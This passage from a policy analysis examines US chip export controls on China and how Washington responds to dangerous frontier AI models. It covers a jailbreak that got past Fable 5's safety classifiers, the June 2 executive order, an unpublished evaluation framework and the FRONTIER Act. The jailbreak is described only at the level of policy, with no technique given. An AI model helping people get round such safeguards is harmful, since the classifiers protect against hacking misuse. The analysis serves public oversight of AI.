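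But the controls did not cause the whole gap in computing power between the United States and China. Epoch AI estimated in May 2025 that, of the computing power in the large AI clusters it had identified, about 75% was in the United States and 15% in China. American companies were also spending far more. In February 2025, Alibaba announced that it would invest about $53 billion over three years, while Amazon expected to spend around $100 billion in 2025 alone. China would probably have trailed even without the controls, though by less.

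China's limited chip production also has older causes. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and under American pressure the Netherlands has kept the most advanced type from China since 2019. BIS then restricted other chipmaking equipment and, in December 2024, the fast memory that AI chips need. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), the Council on Foreign Relations estimated Huawei's production of AI computing power at about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 and expected the share to fall to 2% by 2027. Some of Huawei's chips were made abroad. CSIS estimated that Huawei had obtained more than two million processor dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through intermediaries, which helps explain why BIS tightened the checks on chip factories again in November.

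### Why Chinese models are still close behind

The best Chinese models are only months behind the leading American ones, even at hacking. If the aim was to keep China from having dangerous models at all, the controls have failed. They may still have widened the gap, but nobody can observe how wide it would have been without them. Distillation, published research and chips bought before each round of tighter controls all helped Chinese developers. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023.

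A better argument for the controls is that chips determine how many copies of a model a country can run, as well as how good the model is. A government with ten times as many chips could attempt ten times as many cyberattacks at once, or search ten times as much of its own code for flaws. It could also run more AI systems that design weapons, sort satellite images or do scientific research. On this view, two countries whose best models are nearly equal could still differ greatly in what they can do with them.

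The weak point in this argument is that the Chinese government decides who gets scarce chips. Its intelligence services would get them first, and a shortage would mainly affect commercial companies. The controls may therefore hurt Chinese business more than the Chinese military, at least in the short run. Supporters of the controls can reply that the military can't use a model the country couldn't train, and that civilian industry eventually pays for military technology.

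In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) concludes that the controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and recommends pairing targeted restrictions with investment at home. A delay can still be worthwhile, but officials have seldom said how long they expect it to last or how they plan to use the time.

### Smuggling and late enforcement

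A ban on chips should be easier to enforce than one on software, but BIS has had few people to do it. CNAS reported in 2025 that a single export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. In December 2025 the Justice Department said it had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

Much of the leakage was legal because foreign data centres could rent chips to Chinese companies until November. However, Morrison Foerster notes that BIS now makes "contestable" claims about the legal status of some past arrangements. The government accidentally created another gap in May 2025, when it stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. An older licence requirement for Chinese-owned subsidiaries abroad had moved into the section the rule had rewritten, so companies were unsure whether it still applied. Quartz (2026) reports suspicions that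 some subsidiaries bought Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips in the meantime. BIS did not say until May 31, 2026 that the requirement had applied all along. According to Hogan Lovells, BIS also allowed data centres that held unlicensed chips to keep using them until further notice.

The Megaspeed inquiry shows how slowly enforcement can move. Commerce began investigating the company in 2024, according to a statement by the Commerce and Justice departments quoted in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between the two companies, some of which may have supplied China. In November 2026 Bessent complained that Commerce had acted too late. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow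 up" with China and said, "I understand both sides of it."

If Trump was right, officials let the trade relationship outweigh a danger they had described as grave, which counts against the idea that security always comes first. It doesn't suggest that they were protecting American industry, although delay did suit Nvidia. Criminal investigators also have reasons to move quietly. Garekar reports that Singapore's government repeatedly asked the Justice Department and the FBI for help with its own inquiry and got little.

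Nvidia's assurances deserve less weight than they once did. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips. On December 3, 2026, he told senators that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*. He also said Nvidia had complied with export controls.

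### Nvidia's case for selling to China

Huang has argued for years that giving up the Chinese market is "a disservice to our country". Programmers who learn to write AI software for Nvidia chips find it hard to switch, so China's developers would keep improving an American system if they could buy those chips. If they can't, they will improve Huawei's system instead, and Huawei may then sell a complete alternative to the rest of the world. Sales in China also help pay for Nvidia's research. And while China depends on American chips, Washington can threaten to cut off the supply.

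The argument about research has weakened. China, including Hong Kong, supplied 26% of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2022 and 13% in the year to January 2025, but the amount rose from $7.1 billion to $17.1 billion. Demand for AI chips was growing fast everywhere, and Nvidia kept designing chips it could legally sell to China. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion after the H20 began to require a licence in April 2025. In the latest quarter, China spent $2.4 billion on licensed chips, about 2% of Nvidia's $115.8 billion in revenue. When Nvidia can sell everything it makes, a chip it can't send to China goes to another customer.

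The argument about dependence is stronger, but it assumes that Beijing will accept being dependent. China set up its main state fund for chips in 2014, and its *Made in China 2025* plan of 2015 called for making most of its chips at home. The fund raised more money in 2019 and another $47.5 billion in 2024. Beijing began pursuing its own chips eight years before BIS's first rules, so it would very probably have done so without them.

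The controls probably changed the behaviour of Chinese customers. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance had preferred Nvidia, whose chips were faster and easier to program. Once Washington could stop deliveries with a letter, they had a reason to buy worse chips from Huawei, and their orders gave Huawei money and practice that state funds could not supply. The reversals made this worse, because allowing sales one season and stopping them the next gives Chinese buyers a reason to find another supplier while still providing them with chips. A firm ban would at least deny China the chips, and steady sales would keep some customers loyal.

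### Beijing's charge of containment

China's foreign ministry called the November rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). It accused the United States of overstretching the idea of national security to hold back China's high-tech industries. China had made much the same argument in its 2022 complaint to the World Trade Organization. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

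American officials have supplied much of the evidence for this charge. BIS wrote that the November rule would "undermine the ability" of companies from the listed countries to train advanced models, and it did not limit this to companies with military ties. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule partly because it would protect "America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)). Beijing is right that the United States is trying to slow China's AI industry as a whole, but it doesn't follow that security is a pretext. The same models that write shopping recommendations can break into networks, so a government that fears such attacks can hardly avoid restricting commercial uses too.

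China also restricts exports in the name of security. On December 3, 2024, the day after BIS announced its rules on chipmaking, Beijing banned sales to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips, infrared equipment and ammunition. In October 2025 it claimed the right to license products made abroad if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1% of their value, although it objects to the same kind of "long-arm jurisdiction" in American rules.

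The two governments then bargained over these controls. The United States had just extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms that those companies own by half or more, to stop them from buying through subsidiaries. Squire Patton Boggs reports that Washington suspended this Affiliates Rule until November 9, 2026 in exchange for a suspension of China's October controls on rare earths. The deal did not reduce the risk that blacklisted companies would use subsidiaries. Washington gave up some protection against that risk to get materials its factories and weapons makers needed. That choice is defensible, but it also showed Beijing that the United States will negotiate over its security controls.

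## What other measures could meet the security concern?

The sixth premise of the security case is that no milder measure would meet the concern, so officials have to compare a restriction with the alternatives before imposing it.

A restriction can be worth its cost compared with doing nothing and still be a worse choice than a cheaper measure. In an earlier example, a cut-off that cost $200 million prevented 1.6 attacks, so it was worth its cost if the average attack would have done more than $125 million in damage. Suppose a quick repair of the safeguards would prevent 1.2 attacks for $20 million. The cut-off would then prevent only 0.4 more attacks for an extra $180 million, so it would be the better choice only if the average attack would do more than $450 million in damage.

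### Six alternatives

| Measure | Risk it addresses | Main cost | Room for favouritism |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Government testing before release** | Unknown abilities and weak safeguards | Delay, and skilled staff | Large if the pass mark is secret |
| **Staged release** | Faults that appear only in use | Most customers wait | Large if officials choose who goes first |
| **Vetted access for defenders** | Misuse by unknown customers | Small organisations may miss out | Large, for the same reason |
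| **Controls on named users or countries** | Use by known adversaries | Screening, which proxies can evade | Moderate, since outsiders can question each name |
| **Faster repair of safeguards** | Jailbreaks | More false alarms | Small if every developer has the same deadline |
| **Hardening of likely targets** | Attacks made with any model | Money and years of work | Small, mostly in who gets the grants |

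Government testers can try a model with its safeguards off to learn what it can do, and then with them on to learn how easily people can get round them. These tests measure abilities more dependably than they rule out jailbreaks. American and British testers both examined Fable 5 before its launch, but Amazon still found its technique within days. The American testing body, CAISI, is also small. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, puts its staff at about 30 and its total funding since 2024 at about $30 million, roughly a tenth of what its British counterpart spends.

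A staged release, like that of GPT-5.6, lets a developer fix an early fault without cutting off millions of people. But selected partners have little reason to attack the safeguards, so the developer also needs outsiders who will. Anthropic now invites researchers to submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a site for reporting security flaws.

Under vetted access, the provider checks an organisation and its purpose, then gives it a model with fewer safeguards. Project Glasswing works this way. This approach suits large firms better than the volunteers who maintain open-source code. The government's own needs can also affect who gets access. In the spring the White House opposed adding 70 organisations to Glasswing, partly because it doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both them and the government.

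Controls on named users would have suited the concern about the South Korean carrier, whose access Anthropic removed on request. They do little against a spy who uses someone else's account. Hardening is the only one of the six measures that also protects against Kimi K3.1 Pro and other models that anyone can download, but it can't be done quickly.

By June 12 it was too late to test Fable 5 before release or to launch it in stages. The most likely alternative was to repair its classifiers. Until it had trained a better one, Anthropic could perhaps have used Opus 4.8 for every request to review or fix code, as it already did for flagged requests. Programmers would have lost Fable 5 for much of their work, but other users would have kept it. Glasswing partners could have kept Mythos 5, because they already had permission to use the abilities that Fable 5's classifiers were meant to block.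 BIS can attach conditions to a licence, so Lutnick could have tried to make such an arrangement binding.

This would have protected less against a second, unknown jailbreak, and that risk was the officials' better argument. Sacks's account suggests that they considered repair, though a 90-minute deadline would have ruled it out. Officials have not published a comparison of the options, so they have not established the sixth premise.

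Anthropic has since promised to begin temporary countermeasures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, and to have staff monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. If it keeps these promises, officials will have less reason to withdraw a whole model next time.

### The executive order of June 2

President Trump's executive order of June 2 included several of these measures. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues describe its terms in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*. Agencies were to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director applies that label after consulting other officials.

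According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, a developer may then ask whether a model in development would be covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft of the order had allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware. The firm warns that developers can do little to contest the label, because the record is classified and the order doesn't define the standard.

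All three steps are voluntary. Trump wrote that nothing in the order authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security argues that he could not lawfully have created one without a statute to support it, and he cited none.

Much of the order concerned strengthening cyber defences. Trump gave agencies 30 days to prioritise the defence of military and other national-security systems. He told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where companies and agencies would coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm the findings and decide which patches matter most. The cybersecurity agency CISA was to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models. These are sensible responses to the backlog of unpatched flaws. However, the order did not itself pay for the work. Trump only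 asked the budget office to check whether existing grant programmes had money for AI that detects vulnerabilities.

### A framework that few people have read

The agencies had 60 days to turn the voluntary scheme into a working framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official saying on August 3 that the agencies had met the deadline. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that White House staff went through the framework the next day with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and others. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models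 it covers.

Washington has kept its AI rulebook private, but some of its contents have leaked. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the rulebook covers state-of-the-art closed models that pose a national-security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Developers are to submit models that are nearly ready for launch. Officials from several agencies then review them in high-security environments, where even the developer's employees would have limited access.

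Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported that open-weight models are exempt from the plan. A voluntary American review could hardly stop Moonshot from publishing Kimi. But the exemption also covers American open-weight developers. Officials could ask them to take part, and nobody can recall their models after release. The exemption may not help those developers commercially. Nolan found that some fear customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

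The best-documented reviews happened before the framework existed. They include those of GPT-5.6 and Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber, which Google said in July it had shown to the government before release. In June the White House also urged Meta to join the reviews (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*). Without seeing the thresholds or results, outsiders can't judge whether officials have held newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra to the same standard.

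Officials have a good reason to keep the test questions secret, because developers could train their models on them, but that reason doesn't apply to how officials choose trusted partners or how a company can appeal. The Cato Institute (2026) complains that the public will not even learn which companies are covered. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* warns that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other. That case is hypothetical, but nobody outside the process could detect it. The public also has less information about the models themselves because officials told CAISI in June to pause its public reports on them, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites *The Wall Street Journal*.

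### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would replace letters like Lutnick's with a fixed procedure, at least for the gravest dangers. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and three other members. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold BIS once used for model weights.

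The bill's text, published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The procedure has several stages:

- **Provisional order.** The Secretary can act on a preliminary judgment, but must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger leaves no time for that, the Secretary must explain why in writing. The order expires after 45 days at most.
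- **Hearing.** The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary must show the developer all the information behind the order and prove that adequate evidence supports it.
- **Final order.** The Secretary must give the facts and reasons in writing. The order lasts up to 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after making a new finding on current facts.
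- **Ending the order.** Every order must state what would end it, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer meets those conditions.
- **Oversight.** Congress gets a copy within three days, with a classified annex if necessary. The Secretary must publish final orders and justify any redactions.

The Secretary could also limit an order to particular users or purposes, or apply it only while a certain safeguard is missing. In June, such an order could have barred Fable 5 from answering one kind of request until Anthropic had trained its new classifier.

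Amazon's finding would probably not have met the bill's standard, because a catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Officials would have had to argue that a far worse jailbreak was imminent. Anthropic's best defence was that other models gave the same answers, but the legal effect of that defence would have been uncertain. The bill excludes information that people can already get, but only if it is available from a source "other than a foundation model", so answers from GPT-5.5 and Kimi would not count. Anthropic could instead have relied on another part of the definition, which covers only help with a cyber weapon that is "not publicly available".

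The procedure also has gaps. Courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it, so an 18-day order could end without a judge examining the evidence. The Secretary would choose the hearing officer and would not have to publish a provisional order, and customers such as Legion would have no right to a hearing.

The bill would make this procedure the only way for officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But Lutnick's letter cited diversion to foreign military intelligence. A future Secretary could give that lesser reason and claim that export controls were still available. Congress could prevent this by applying the same deadlines and hearing rights to any security order that withdraws a hosted model.

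### Who should judge the danger?

Rasser, who works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology think tank, proposes an independent agency built around CAISI. It would review models for 30 days before release and could run a 72-hour emergency review of a specific claim. Its response would depend on the danger: a patch and monitoring for a narrow jailbreak, narrower access and more record-keeping for a moderate increase in misuse, and an emergency order only for an acute threat. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding warranted a patch.

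To keep the agency independent, Rasser recommends fixed, staggered terms for its leaders, funding from Congress instead of industry fees, and several competing outside evaluators. These rules would make it harder for a president to punish a developer or for a developer to influence its regulator. The FRONTIER Act leaves emergency decisions with the Commerce Secretary, the official who signed the June order.

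The bill relies on government-licensed private verifiers for routine checks. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would each have to hire one. The verifier could see unredacted records and would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours. Because the developer hires the verifier, a strict one might lose business. The bill tries to counter this with conflict-of-interest rules and annual reports to Congress on whether verifiers are independent.

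Dean Ball had proposed a similar scheme in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Under it, private bodies overseen by government would certify developers that volunteer. In return, those developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models. In May 2026, Ball and Kevin Frazier made the simpler suggestion that developers show new models to CAISI a few weeks before release. The James Madison Institute notes that this would need no new law, and it opposes a compulsory checkpoint because a later administration could use it as a political tool.

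Anthropic wants the rules "codified in strong regulation and applied equally across frontier model developers". Rich companies can afford compliance better than smaller rivals, so Anthropic might benefit commercially, but equal rules would have addressed its complaint about GPT-5.5. The Atlantic Council adds that legislation would bind the next administration too. In June, OpenAI proposed strengthening CAISI and creating federal rules that would override state laws, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026).

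The Great American AI Act, an earlier draft from Obernolte and Trahan, would establish CAISI in law and authorise $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. That would help with any of these designs, since each needs competent testers.

### Objections, and which designs answer them

Voluntary reviews can become compulsory in practice. After June, a developer that declines one has to consider that Commerce might restrict its model. Levi and colleagues point out that the developer may also lose government contracts or early access to other companies' models. In a separate commentary, the Cato Institute (2026) sees a particular risk of retaliation with AI because people use it to create expressive content, so officials could punish a company for what its model writes. A statute that makes one procedure the only route to a restriction would remove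 most of the threat, if Congress also closed the gap for export controls. Ball's scheme instead rewards developers with protection from lawsuits, but that protection could be so valuable that few could realistically refuse it.

Developers can also avoid a law that applies above a published threshold, such as 10²⁶ operations, by stopping just below it. The FRONTIER Act closes one loophole by counting later rounds of training. But officials can only raise its threshold, not lower it, so a more efficient model could be just as dangerous as those the law covers and still be exempt. A better design would publish the abilities that matter, such as taking over a defended network without help, and keep the test networks secret. The June 2 order provides for secret tests, but officials have not published the standard.

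Secret evidence is harder to deal with, because a company can't answer a claim it hasn't seen and officials can't publish a working jailbreak. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would see the evidence, though its staff would need security clearances for anything classified. It would be fairer to add outside experts with clearances, chosen by a court instead of the Secretary. They could repeat the government's tests and publish only whether the results support the order. Such experts would be hard to find. SmarterX notes that leading developers pay enormous sums to hire the people able to audit them.

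People who defend Lutnick's method usually say that careful procedure takes too long in an emergency. The FRONTIER Act deals with this concern better than Rasser's plan, because the Secretary could stop a model at once and justify the decision afterwards. Under Rasser's plan, the agency would have to finish a 72-hour review before ordering anything. That is slow if an attack is under way, but it would have been fast enough to be useful in June. Trying Amazon's prompts on GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 would probably have taken hours, and a review that began with Jassy's call to Bessent on Thursday could have finished by Sunday.
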